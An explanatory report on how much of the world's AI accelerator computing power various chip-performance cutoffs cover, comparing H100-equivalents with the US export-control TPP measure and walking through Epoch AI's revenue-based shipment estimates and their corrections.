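# How AI computing power is spread across chips of different performance

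## Performance cutoffs and the share of computing power they cover

AI accelerators are chips specialized for the arithmetic used to train and run AI models. The best-known are Nvidia's data-center GPUs (graphics processing units), but Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators. These five companies had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. The chips differ widely in speed. Google's TPUv7, for example, can perform about seven times as many operations per second as Nvidia's A100 from 2020. A rule that applies only to chips above a performance cutoff therefore covers only part of the world's AI computing power. That share depends on where the cutoff is set and how many chips of each model exist.

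Governments use performance cutoffs because an export rule has to identify the goods it applies to, and a list of product names goes out of date when new chips launch. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's office for export rules, wrote a performance definition into law in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Proposals to build governance features into the chips themselves, such as location reporting or a licence without which the chip stops working, also need a cutoff. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, argue that hardware is a good place to regulate because, unlike data and algorithms, it can't be copied for free. They add that high-end data-center AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a well-placed cutoff could leave ordinary electronics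 unaffected. In early December 2026, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill, as Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. One would bar sales to China of chips on the level of Blackwell, Nvidia's generation after the H100 and H200, for at least 18 months.

### Counting operations

Chip makers state a chip's speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), the number of additions and multiplications it can perform each second. The datasheet figure is a theoretical peak. By industry convention, one multiply-accumulate (D = A × B + C), the step that a matrix multiplication repeats, counts as two operations.

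The number of operations a chip performs per second depends on how many bits it uses for each number. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces Nvidia's hardware from the 32-bit and 64-bit formats of scientific computing to 16-bit support in 2016 and 4-bit formats in 2024. As a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the rate. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers.

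Since 2020, Nvidia's datasheets have also quoted higher rates for sparse matrices, in which at least two of every four neighboring numbers are zero and the chip can skip the zeros. The H100's sparse 16-bit rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second, the same as its dense 8-bit rate, so the two are easy to confuse. The two measures that matter for cutoffs both use dense rates.

### H100-equivalents and total processing performance

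Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, an open database of accelerator shipments, expresses computing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak dense 8-bit operations per second divided by those of an H100. The peak is 624 trillion for an A100 and 1,979 trillion for an H100, so an A100 counts as 0.315 H100e. This value is multiplied by the number of chips to get a total. For example, a row of data in Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* converts 147,645 A100s from early 2022 into 46,554 H100e. Epoch chose 8-bit arithmetic because it understands that the major labs now use it widely, both for training and for running finished models.

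US export law uses total processing performance (TPP) instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security sets it at 2 × the peak trillions of multiply-accumulates per second × the bit length of the operation. Datasheets already include the factor of 2, so in practice TPP is the datasheet rate in trillions times the number of bits. For the H100 at 16 bits:

989 × 16 = 15,824

At 8 bits the calculation is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, the same apart from rounding. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the speed a chip gains from shorter numbers, so a maker can't raise a chip's TPP just by quoting a lower-precision rate. If different formats give different products, the highest one counts. The 2023 rule's main cutoff is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16.

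For any chip whose 8-bit rate is twice its 16-bit rate, dividing TPP by about 15,830 gives H100e. Epoch notes that this is the usual case. The conversion fails for chips that run no faster in 8-bit than in 16-bit arithmetic, and the important ones are AMD's MI250X and Google's TPU v4. The rates in this table are dense datasheet figures in trillions of operations per second, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The H20 is a slower chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

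| Chip | 16-bit rate | 8-bit rate | H100e | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | 1.00 | 15,832 |
| AMD MI250X | 383 | 383 | 0.19 | 6,128 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 | 0.32 | 4,992 |
| Google TPU v4 | 275 | 275 | 0.14 | 4,400 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | 0.15 | 2,368 |

The MI250X ranks above the A100 by TPP but well below it by H100e. The TPU v4 has nearly twice the TPP of the H20 but a slightly lower H100e. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a chip meets a cutoff. A TPP of 4,800 corresponds to about 0.30 H100e, and the MI250X exceeds the first value but not the second. Both rankings are valid, because the MI250X has the higher peak on 16-bit workloads and the A100 has the higher peak on 8-bit workloads. The right measure is the one that matches the workloads the rule is meant to cover.

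The choice between H100e and TPP matters more for older chips. Nvidia's first matrix-multiplication units, in 2017, took 16-bit inputs, and 8-bit support came with later generations. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) uses each chip's top rating at 8 bits or more. A chip without fast 8-bit arithmetic is therefore counted at its 16-bit rate, while the H100 is counted at double its own 16-bit rate, so such a chip gets half the weight in H100e that it would get in TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues object to a larger mismatch in popular accounts of Nvidia's progress, which compare 16-bit rates on old chips with 4-bit rates on new ones. They estimate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of improvement. H100e avoids most of the problem by stopping at 8 bits, but TPP seems the safer ranking for comparisons that reach back to 2017.

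A chip's specifications are sometimes uncertain. According to You and colleagues, published 16-bit rates for variants of Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations per second. Multiplying by 16 gives a TPP of 4,480 to 6,400, a range that includes the 4,800 cutoff. The choice of datasheet can therefore determine whether hundreds of thousands of chips are counted above or below the cutoff.

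### The covered share

Suppose makers have shipped n units of each chip model, and each unit has performance p. The covered share at a cutoff c is then

covered share = (sum of n × p over models with p ≥ c) ÷ (sum of n × p over all models)

The performance measure used to set the cutoff can differ from the one used to add up computing power. For example, one can calculate the share of total H100e in chips with a TPP of at least 4,800. This is often the natural approach when the cutoff comes from an existing rule.

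A toy market with three models shows how the formula behaves.

| Model | H100e per chip | Units | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.0 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Middle | 1.0 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Slow | 0.25 | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| All | | 1,000,000 | 650,000 |

A cutoff of 1.0 H100e covers the Fast and Middle chips. Together they hold 200,000 + 300,000 = 500,000 of the 650,000 H100e, or 77% of the computing power, but they make up only 400,000 of the million chips, or 40%. The shares differ because covered chips average 1.25 H100e, while the average across the whole market is 0.65 (40% × 1.25 ÷ 0.65 = 77%). Whenever a cutoff excludes some slower chips, it covers a larger share of computing power than of chips, and the gap is wider when the chips are more unequal. This helps anyone enforcing a rule, because they have to track a smaller share of the chips than the share of computing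 power the rule covers.

Real figures show a similar pattern when sorted by maker instead of speed. Epoch AI estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all accelerators, and that these accounted for over 66% of total computing power. The average Nvidia chip was therefore nearly twice as fast as the average chip from the other four makers.

The coverage curve plots the covered share against the cutoff. In the toy market, the share is 100% up to a cutoff of 0.25, then 77% up to 1.0, 31% up to 2.0, and zero beyond that. The curve drops once for each chip model and is flat in between. Raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.9 does not change the share, but raising it from 1.0 to 1.01 lowers it by 46 percentage points. When assessing a proposed cutoff, it is therefore most useful to know which models are just above and just below it.

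A small change in a performance cutoff can change how a chip is regulated. Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), chips with a TPP below 21,000 can get case-by-case review for export to China instead of near-automatic refusal, provided they also stay under a limit on memory bandwidth. *BIS Reverses Course*, an article by the infrastructure vendor Introl, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H200 and 20,800 for AMD's MI325X. The MI325X is 1% below the cutoff and would not have qualified for case-by-case review if the cutoff had been 20,500.

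The actual rules also depend on more than a single TPP cutoff. Besides chips that meet the 4,800 cutoff, the 2023 rule covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance per square millimeter of silicon is high enough. It exempts chips below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centers. For data-center chips, the covered share at 4,800 is therefore a minimum for what the rule controls. The covered share at the 2026 cutoff of 21,000 is also a minimum, because a chip below that cutoff can still fail the rule's bandwidth test.

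A per-chip cutoff also doesn't limit how much computing power a buyer can assemble, since four Middle chips have the same total rating as two Fast ones. It does change how many chips the buyer needs, and therefore how much electricity and networking. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and calculate that the recent loosening would shrink it to 3.54. Very roughly, a buyer who once needed two dozen permitted chips to match one forbidden chip would need four. The Bureau seems to have recognized this problem, since its 2026 rule also limits quantity. Exports of a product to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States.

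### New chips and chips already in use

The stock is all the computing power shipped up to a given date, and the flow is what ships in one quarter or year. The same performance cutoff usually covers different shares of the stock and the flow, because each year's chips are faster than those already installed.

In this example, the toy market is the stock at the end of year one. In year two, makers drop Middle and ship 300,000 Fast chips, which add 600,000 H100e, and 100,000 Slow chips, which add 25,000. A cutoff of 2.0 covers 600,000 ÷ 625,000, or 96%, of the flow. The stock is now 1,275,000 H100e, and Fast chips make up 800,000 of that, or 63%. If the rule took effect at the start of year two and binds only new chips, it excludes the 200,000 H100e of Fast chips from year one, although they are identical to the new ones, and covers 600,000 ÷ 1,275,000, or 47%, of the stock. An advocate of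 the rule could correctly quote its 96% share of the flow, and a critic its 47% share of the stock.

How long older chips matter depends on how fast shipments grow. If the computing power shipped each year grows by a factor of g, and has done so for a long time, the total stock grows by the same factor. The stock a year ago was 1/g of today's, so 1 − 1/g of today's stock is less than a year old. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power sold has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that pace, 60% of the stock is under a year old and 84% is under two, so a rule that applies only to new chips would soon cover most of the stock. If growth slowed to 1.5 times a year, the figures would be 33% and 56%. This calculation ignores retirements, as does Epoch's count of the stock, and retirements would only raise the share of newer chips. Still, chips stay in serious use for years.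 Among leading designs since Nvidia's V100 of 2017, Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it.

A fixed cutoff also covers a growing share of new computing power over time. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, a cutoff set at the speed of today's flagship would be half the flagship's speed about 17 months later, and chips not considered top-end would be reaching it.

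Bills and proposals differ in whether they act on the flow of chips or the existing stock. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of that bill that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, it would require covered chips to have a security mechanism when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. This rule acts mainly on the flow, though it also covers older chips that change hands abroad. It does not apply to chips that stay in the United States, where 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up, by Epoch AI's customs-based estimate. The covered share is therefore an upper limit on the share an export rule affects.

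By contrast, the draft treaty in Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have its parties track new chip production and locate existing chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e in one place outside a monitored facility. This limit applies to the combined computing power of a collection of chips, so it covers slow chips too. For example, 51 A100s would exceed it. The choice of measure also matters here, because it takes 83 MI250X chips to exceed 16 H100e but only 42 to exceed the TPP of 16 H100s.

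### Which chips are in the total

The share of computing power that a cutoff covers depends on which measure ranks the chips and which chips count toward the total. Both are chosen before anyone looks at sales data, and the second choice can matter more. Adding five million gaming cards of 0.1 H100e each to the first-year toy market raises the total from 650,000 to 1,150,000 H100e. The covered share at a cutoff of 1.0 then falls from 77% to 43%, even though the data-center chips are the same.

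Epoch AI counts dedicated accelerators from the five large designers, starting in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest, and excludes consumer chips. On that basis, its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's stock in January 2026 at more than 15 million H100e. Most of the underlying unit counts are estimated from revenue and prices and are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. If the count of Slow chips in the three-model toy market were off by that much, the share covered at a cutoff of 1.0 could be anywhere from 69% to 83%.

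## How chip shipments are estimated from revenue

A coverage curve requires a unit count for every chip model, but chip makers rarely publish these counts. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates Nvidia's counts from the revenue the company reports for data-center computing. It splits that revenue among chip models, divides each model's share by an average price to get units, and multiplies the units by the model's H100e value.

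Estimating chip shipments from Nvidia's compute revenue takes some judgment because that revenue includes other products. It excludes most networking equipment but includes some software and cloud rental, which made up about $2 billion of roughly $100 billion in 2024. Epoch AI deducts 1–4% for these. The revenue also includes server parts other than GPUs. By one estimate, a complete eight-GPU H100 server sold for about 38% more than its GPUs alone. But other companies assemble most servers, so Epoch estimates that these parts make up less than 10% of Nvidia's data-center revenue and widens its price ranges to account for them.

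Epoch AI splits revenue among chip models mostly by using what Nvidia's executives tell investors. They said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter that ended in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the next quarter. For the H20, Epoch AI relies largely on China's share of sales, which was about 13% in 2024. The prices it uses come from press reports, analysts and remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who suggested in March 2024 that a Blackwell chip would cost $30,000 to $40,000. The price range for the H100 and H200 falls from $27,000–35,000 in 2023, when buyers faced a shortage, to $22,000–30,000 in 2025.

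### A worked quarter

NVIDIA reported data-center revenue of $51.2 billion for the quarter that ended on October 26, 2025. Constellation Research's *Nvidia's Q3 stellar as data center revenue up 66%* splits this into $43.03 billion for compute and $8.19 billion for networking. Deducting 2.5% of the compute revenue for software and cloud rental leaves $41.95 billion in hardware revenue.

Three product lines account for nearly all of the revenue: Hopper (the H100 and H200), the B200, and the B300, a mid-2025 upgrade of the B200. Epoch's unit counts imply a revenue split of about 5%, 30% and 65%, respectively. The prices in this table are the geometric means of Epoch's ranges.

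| Chip | Revenue | Price | Units | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100/H200 | $2.10 billion | $25,700 | 82,000 | 1.00 | 82,000 |
| B200 | $12.58 billion | $37,200 | 338,000 | 2.53 | 855,000 |
| B300 | $27.27 billion | $43,200 | 631,000 | 2.53 | 1,595,000 |
| All | $41.95 billion | | 1,051,000 | | 2,532,000 |

The H20 is missing because it brought in only about $50 million that quarter, according to the market-research firm TrendForce. That is about 0.1% of compute revenue.

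Nvidia's fiscal quarters don't match calendar quarters, so Epoch AI assumes that chips ship at a constant daily rate within each fiscal quarter. The fiscal quarter that ended on October 26, 2025 had 91 days, 26 of them in October, so about 180,000 of its 631,000 B300s (631,000 × 26 ÷ 91) fall in the fourth calendar quarter. Epoch's chip-by-chip table of January 2026 has 180,066 in its row for that quarter. The table's Nvidia figures therefore stop in late October, and reading the row as a full quarter would wrongly suggest that sales collapsed.

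The revenue split affects the estimate of total computing power less than it affects the estimate of how that power is distributed across chips. Suppose 10% of the hardware revenue, about $4.2 billion, came from Hopper instead of the B300. The total would fall by only 3%, because the same money buys more of the cheaper chips. But Hopper's share of the quarter's computing power would rise from 3% to 10%. An estimate can therefore be good enough for measuring growth in computing power but unreliable for measuring how much of it a cutoff covers.

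### Nvidia's own count

In October 2025, Huang gave figures that are the most useful check on the model so far. CRN's *7 Big Nvidia Products, Partnerships And Takeaways From GTC DC 2025* (2025) reports that Nvidia had shipped six million Blackwell GPUs and earned $100 billion from Hopper, excluding China. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Dismisses AI Bubble Concerns, Reportedly Projects $500B in GPU Sales* (2025) puts Hopper shipments at four million GPUs. Each Blackwell chip contains two large pieces of silicon, and small print on Huang's slide indicates that Nvidia counted each piece as a GPU. Epoch AI therefore counts the six million GPUs as three million chips.

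Epoch's model gives 4.3 million Hopper and 2.54 million Blackwell chips over the same period. The total, 6.84 million, is within 3% of Nvidia's seven million, but the Blackwell count is 15% below Nvidia's. Measured in H100e, Blackwell provides 60% of the two generations' combined computing power in the model and 65% by Nvidia's count. The model therefore seems to understate how much of the computing power comes from the fastest chips.

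Epoch AI suggests that it may have assigned too much revenue to Hopper, that its Blackwell prices may be too high, or that cheaper Blackwell variants may have sold better than it assumed. The revenue figures lend some support to the first explanation. Epoch's split gives Hopper about $126 billion, well above the $100 billion that Huang stated. Moving $18 billion from Hopper to Blackwell would account for the missing 460,000 Blackwell chips, and the remaining $108 billion would match four million Hopper chips at a plausible $27,000 each. This explanation remains uncertain because Huang's figures look rounded and Epoch considers Nvidia's commentary on the split fairly specific.

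A remark by Nvidia also suggests that Epoch's table undercounts Blackwell chips. Nvidia said that by April 2025 the largest cloud companies were installing almost 1,000 racks of 72 Blackwell GPUs every week. At that pace, they would install about 940,000 chips in 13 weeks, while Epoch's table lists 650,000 for the second quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence because the pace may not have held for the whole quarter, but it agrees with Huang's count.

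The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence for the model than the Blackwell figure, because Epoch AI partly fitted its Hopper prices to Huang's count. Epoch's *Changelog* reports that a bug found in January 2026 had made the model use higher prices than intended. Fixing it pushed the Hopper count above Nvidia's disclosure, so Epoch raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed.

Company counts can also be ambiguous. In March 2025, Automotive Dive reported from another Huang presentation that Nvidia had already sold 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs that year to the four largest US cloud providers. Epoch's table lists about 720,000 Blackwell chips shipped to all customers by the end of that month. Counting two GPUs per chip reduces Nvidia's number to 1.8 million, but that is still far above Epoch's figure and hard to reconcile with a total of three million shipped seven months later.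 The slide probably counted orders instead of deliveries.

Analysts quoted by Reuters estimated that Nvidia shipped about one million H20s in 2024, for more than $12 billion, which is close to the 963,000 in Epoch's table. The two estimates aren't fully independent, because Epoch used the same Reuters report when setting its H20 price, but it took the revenue from Nvidia's accounts.

### Google and AMD

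Google doesn't sell most of its TPUs (tensor processing units), so Epoch AI estimates shipments from the revenue of Broadcom, the chip designer that has the TPUs manufactured and sells them to Google. Broadcom's AI chip revenue for its 2024 fiscal year was $12.2 billion, and custom accelerators made up 65–70% of it, or $8–8.5 billion. The other main customer was Meta, whose spending of about $987 million is public because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board. That leaves roughly $7–7.5 billion from Google. For 2025, Epoch estimates about $12 billion from Google.

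Epoch estimates the price Google pays Broadcom per chip by adding up the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts, then dividing by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. A TPU v6e costs about $1,750 to make, so Google pays $3,500 if Broadcom's margin is 50% and $5,000 if it is 65%. The margin alone can change the estimated number of chips by more than 40%. Price estimates for the newer v7 differ even more. One semiconductor research firm put the price at $8,000, while Epoch uses about $12,000, in line with two other reports. At the lower price, the same spending would buy 50% more chips.

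The least certain input is probably the mix of TPU models, for which Epoch AI relies heavily on conversations with experts. In January 2026, it revised its estimates to assume a faster switch to new models and lower Broadcom margins. Epoch AI reports that the revision raised its estimate of the TPUs' total computing power by 36% but the number of chips by only 5%. A v6e counts as 0.93 H100e and the v5e it replaced as 0.20, so assuming an earlier switch shifts a lot of the estimated computing power from chips that perform far below the H100 to chips just below it.

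Isolating Google's spending has since become harder. Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* relays that Broadcom is also increasing shipments of TPUs for Anthropic and of custom chips for OpenAI and Meta. Errors also matter more at current volumes. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026.

AMD's accounts combine its accelerators with ordinary server processors. The company has disclosed that accelerator revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024, but for the second quarter of 2025 Epoch AI can only place it between $0.8 and $1.3 billion. The MI325X's price is also uncertain, at $10,000 to $20,000. As a result, the 90% interval for that quarter's MI325X shipments runs from 16,000 to 44,000. The MI325X is just below the 2026 export cutoff, so uncertainty about its shipments directly affects estimates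 of the share covered at nearby cutoffs. However, AMD's whole line supplies only about 6% of the computing power in Epoch's table.

### Huawei and Cambricon

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and instead combines other analysts' shipment estimates. Most put 2024 shipments of the Ascend 910B at 400,000 to 450,000, although the *Financial Times* reported only 200,000. The estimates for 2025 differ more, mainly in the mix of chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 152,000 of the 910B and 653,000 of the faster 910C, while the investment research firm Bernstein expected 350,000 of each. Bernstein's total is 13% lower in chips but about 30% lower in H100e, because it includes fewer 910Cs, which each have more than twice the computing power of a 910B.

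Epoch uses 200,000 and 600,000, close to the figures from SemiAnalysis, whose work it considers more detailed. It does not use the US Commerce Department's figure of 200,000 for all types of Ascend chip, which may cover only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. The choice of figure greatly affects estimates of China's computing power but matters much less for worldwide estimates. Epoch estimates all Huawei accelerators in 2025 at 530,000 H100e, compared with more than 10 million H100e sold by all the makers it tracks.

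Epoch AI has since added Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer whose annual report lists the number of chips it sold, 117,436 in 2025. Subtracting about 7,200 small embedded chips leaves about 110,000 units of its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590. This is the most direct count for any maker, but the chip's speed is uncertain. Published rates are 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, for a TPP of 4,096, and 345 trillion at 16 bits, for a TPP of 5,520. Bernstein gives a TPP of 4,493. As with the Ascend 910B, whether the chip meets the US cutoff of 4,800 depends on which specification is used.

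### Amazon and the Trainium2 correction

The largest known error in Epoch AI's data was in the estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chip. The first estimate, by You and colleagues, was based on two data-center campuses that Amazon built for Anthropic in Indiana and Mississippi. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that the campuses held about 1.3 million of the chips. The researchers judged this to be roughly half of all Trainium2s, considered a total of two to three million plausible, and settled on 2.5 million. In a note to its January table, Epoch AI said it was relatively confident that shipments exceeded two million.

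In February 2026, Amazon announced that 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". The following month Epoch AI cut its estimate to match.

Two inputs to the first estimate were wrong. The campuses probably held about one million chips at the end of 2025, because the earlier figure included chips that Amazon was expected to bring online at the Indiana site by early January. And if Amazon's total is right, the campuses held nearly three-quarters of all Trainium2s instead of half. The data-center method still overestimated the total when Epoch AI repeated it with updated campus figures, giving 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Satellite images can provide a good minimum for a company's chips, but little information about how many are elsewhere.

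A supply-chain forecast was more accurate. In early 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley predicted at least 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year, based on the packaging capacity that Amazon's suppliers had reserved at TSMC, the contract manufacturer. You et al. knew of this forecast and thought it too low. Epoch now estimates 1.1 million for 2025 in its revised series.

Epoch's January table still contains the old number. Replacing it removes about 740,000 H100e and lowers Trainium2's share of the table's computing power from 9% to 5%. A Trainium2 is about two-thirds as fast as an H100, so the correction raises the share of computing power in chips at least as fast as an H100 from about 66% to 69%.

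Estimates for Amazon's older chips disagree even more. The research firm Omdia counted 1.3 million Amazon accelerators deployed in 2024, which could include about a million older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. A chart by SemiAnalysis implies only about 200,000. Each chip counts as roughly 0.19 H100e, so even the high figure adds only about 1% to the world total.

### Revenue share and computing power

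Revenue is much easier to find than unit counts, but cost per H100e differs too much between chips for a chip's share of sales to be used as its share of computing power. The table uses representative prices from Epoch AI's data, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Chip | Price | H100e per chip | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | $12,000 | 0.15 | $80,000 |
| Nvidia H100/H200 | $25,000 | 1.00 | $25,000 |
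| Nvidia B300 | $43,000 | 2.53 | $17,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | $37,000 | 2.53 | $14,600 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | $4,000 | 0.67 | $5,900 |
| Google TPU v6e | $4,100 | 0.93 | $4,400 |

Among Nvidia's chips, the H20 is the clearest example of a chip with a larger share of spending than of computing power. In Epoch's table, it accounts for about 7% of total spending on Nvidia's AI chips from 2022 to October 2025, but about 2% of their computing power. In 2024, it made up 25% of Nvidia's AI chips, 13% of the spending and 4% of the computing power. Chinese buyers paid so much per operation partly because export rules kept them from buying faster Nvidia chips. The H20 also has strengths that H100e doesn't measure, such as its memory.

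TPUs and Trainium, by contrast, provide more computing power per dollar than average. In the third quarter of 2025, using the corrected figure for Trainium2, the TPU v6e accounted for about 6% of spending on all tracked accelerators and 18% of their computing power. Nvidia accounted for 79% of spending and 64% of computing power.

Much of this gap comes from Nvidia's profit margin. As Epoch AI notes in a study of chip prices, Google and Amazon pay their suppliers' costs plus a fairly modest margin, while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin, which is about 75% of the sale price. Production costs are much closer. A B200 costs about $6,400 to make, or $2,500 per H100e, compared with about $1,900 for a v6e. An outside buyer of TPUs would probably pay more than Google does.

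These comparisons also depend on the performance measure. The B300 delivers less performance per dollar than the B200 when measured in H100e, but Epoch AI finds that it delivers about a third more when measured in TPP. The B300 is about 1.5 times as fast as the B200 in 4-bit arithmetic, which counts toward TPP but not H100e. The two chips are equally fast in 8-bit arithmetic.

Estimates of coverage based on revenue can therefore be too low or too high. Among Nvidia's chips in 2024, the estimate was too low because revenue gave too much weight to the slow H20. Across all makers in late 2025, it was too high because revenue gave too little weight to custom chips, most of which are slower than an H100. In the third quarter of 2025, chips at least as fast as an H100 accounted for 84% of spending but supplied about 72% of the computing power.

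### Simplifications that shift the distribution

Epoch AI treats sales of some products as zero. The most relevant is Nvidia's L40, a slower data-center GPU launched around the same time as the H100. The model includes L40 revenue in Hopper revenue, so it counts slower chips as faster ones and makes coverage look too high. One analyst forecast L40 sales of $2–3 billion for 2023. At that year's H100 prices, the model would have counted those sales as 65,000 to 98,000 H100s, or 7–11% of its count for the year. The effect on the total through 2025 is much smaller. L40 sales would have to approach $20 billion to explain the gap in Hopper revenue, and Epoch AI finds that hard to believe.

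The model also merges the H200 with the H100. The two have the same peak speed, so merging them can't move any computing power across a cutoff based on H100e or TPP. It affects the chip count only through the price, which Epoch AI estimates is about $4,000 higher for the H200 because of its extra memory. But the merged data can't show what a memory-bandwidth limit like the one in the 2026 export rule covers.

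Epoch AI counts the slower Blackwell chip, the B100, as a B200 because it assumes few B100s were sold. It also gives all Blackwell chips the rating of those in Nvidia's combined CPU-and-GPU systems, which is 10% higher than that of standalone B200s and B300s. If a fifth of Blackwell chips were standalone versions, the model would overstate the generation's computing power by about 2%. The error would matter more with a cutoff of 2.4 H100e, because the model would place every Blackwell chip above it, including standalone chips that should be rated at about 2.3.

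Ignoring retired chips matters less, because older chips make up little of the computing power in Epoch's table. All the A100s and their Chinese variants sold since 2022 account for about 2% of it, and all chips shipped before 2024 account for about 9%.

Besides gaming GPUs, Epoch AI leaves out several smaller accelerator makers, whose effect is harder to assess. It thinks their chips together provide less than 10% of the world's AI computing power. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its own accelerators, mostly models far slower than an H100, and including them would lower the covered share. Intel's Gaudi 3 is roughly equal to an H100 on paper, but Intel probably missed its target of selling 200,000 to 250,000 of them in 2025.

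The width of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals varies by maker. For the third quarter of 2025, the 90% interval is 461,000 to 638,000 for the B300 and 24,000 to 78,000 for the TPU v7. According to a note in the table, the intervals for Huawei should not be taken too literally. The Trainium2 estimate also had a plausible range, but the true figure was well below it.

Errors in Epoch's chip counts change the covered share only if they differ in proportion between fast and slow chips. Suppose the counts were right for chips at least as fast as an H100, but the true count of every slower chip was 1.5 times Epoch's estimate. The covered share at the H100's level would then be 59% instead of 69%. If Epoch had overcounted the slower chips by the same factor, the share would be 77%. Epoch is unlikely to be off by the same factor for every slower chip, because these chips come from several makers and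 Epoch estimates their numbers from largely separate evidence.

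## 2017 to 2022: one Nvidia generation at a time held most of the computing power

Epoch AI's shipment tables begin in 2022. The best evidence for earlier years is a series Epoch AI published in February 2025. It estimates how much installed computing power each generation of Nvidia's data-center GPUs supplied in each quarter, based on dense 16-bit rates. Nvidia released Pascal in 2016, Volta in 2017 with the V100, Ampere in 2020 with the A100, and Hopper in 2022 with the H100. The table shows each generation's computing power in 10^18 FLOP/s and its share of Nvidia's total.

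| Quarter | Volta | Ampere | Volta share | Ampere share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2018 | 5.1 | 0 | 75% | 0% |
| Q1 2020 | 64 | 0 | 96% | 0% |
| Q4 2020 | 100 | 34 | 74% | 24% |
| Q2 2021 | 110 | 110 | 50% | 49% |
| Q4 2021 | 110 | 220 | 33% | 66% |
| Q4 2022 | 110 | 740 | 12% | 87% |

From 2018 to 2022, the leading Nvidia generation always held at least half of the total computing power. The data for 2017 are too sparse to use. They show Volta at 100% in the first quarter, before Nvidia had announced the V100, and Pascal at 53% in the last quarter.

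Volta lost its lead because Ampere's computing power grew more than tenfold from early 2021 to the end of 2022, while Volta's stayed at about 110 units. A V100 performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second and an A100 performs 312 trillion. If those two models made up all of the computing power, there were still about 2.5 V100s for every A100 when the two generations drew level.

The V100 has a TPP of 2,000 and the A100 one of 4,992. By Epoch's figures, any cutoff between those values would have covered none of Nvidia's computing power at the start of 2020, about half by mid-2021 and 87% by the end of 2022.

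### Why old chips lose share so quickly

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's installed computing power has grown about 2.3 times a year since 2019. If shipments grow at that rate too, 1 − 1/2.3, or 57%, of the stock is less than a year old. Each earlier year's shipments are smaller by another factor of 2.3, so the stock adds up as a geometric series:

57% + 25% + 11% + 5% + … = 100%

Chips more than three years old make up only about 8%, even if nobody has thrown away a single one.

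This growth comes partly from faster chips and partly from more of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, which is a factor of 1.62 a year. The remaining factor of about 1.4 a year comes from growth in the number of chips.

The same arithmetic gives the time a generation takes to lose its majority. Suppose it holds a share s of the stock when its successor takes over all new sales. After x more years the stock has grown by a factor of 2.3^x, so the old generation's share is s ÷ 2.3^x. It reaches one half when

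x = ln(2s) ÷ ln(2.3)

Volta held 95% of the computing power in the third quarter of 2020, just before Ampere took over sales. The formula gives x = 0.77 years, so Ampere should have caught up with Volta about nine months later, in the second quarter of 2021. In Epoch's series, it did catch up in that quarter.

Epoch AI also finds that a generation's share of the total tends to fall below half about four years after its introduction. Ampere took over sales a little over three years after Volta's introduction, and newer chips diluted Volta's share to less than half over the next nine months. Ampere was similarly about three years old when Hopper began to displace it in early 2023, and its share fell to 47% in the first quarter of 2024. This decline took about a year, somewhat longer than the formula predicts, because Nvidia's total grew only 1.9 times over that year.

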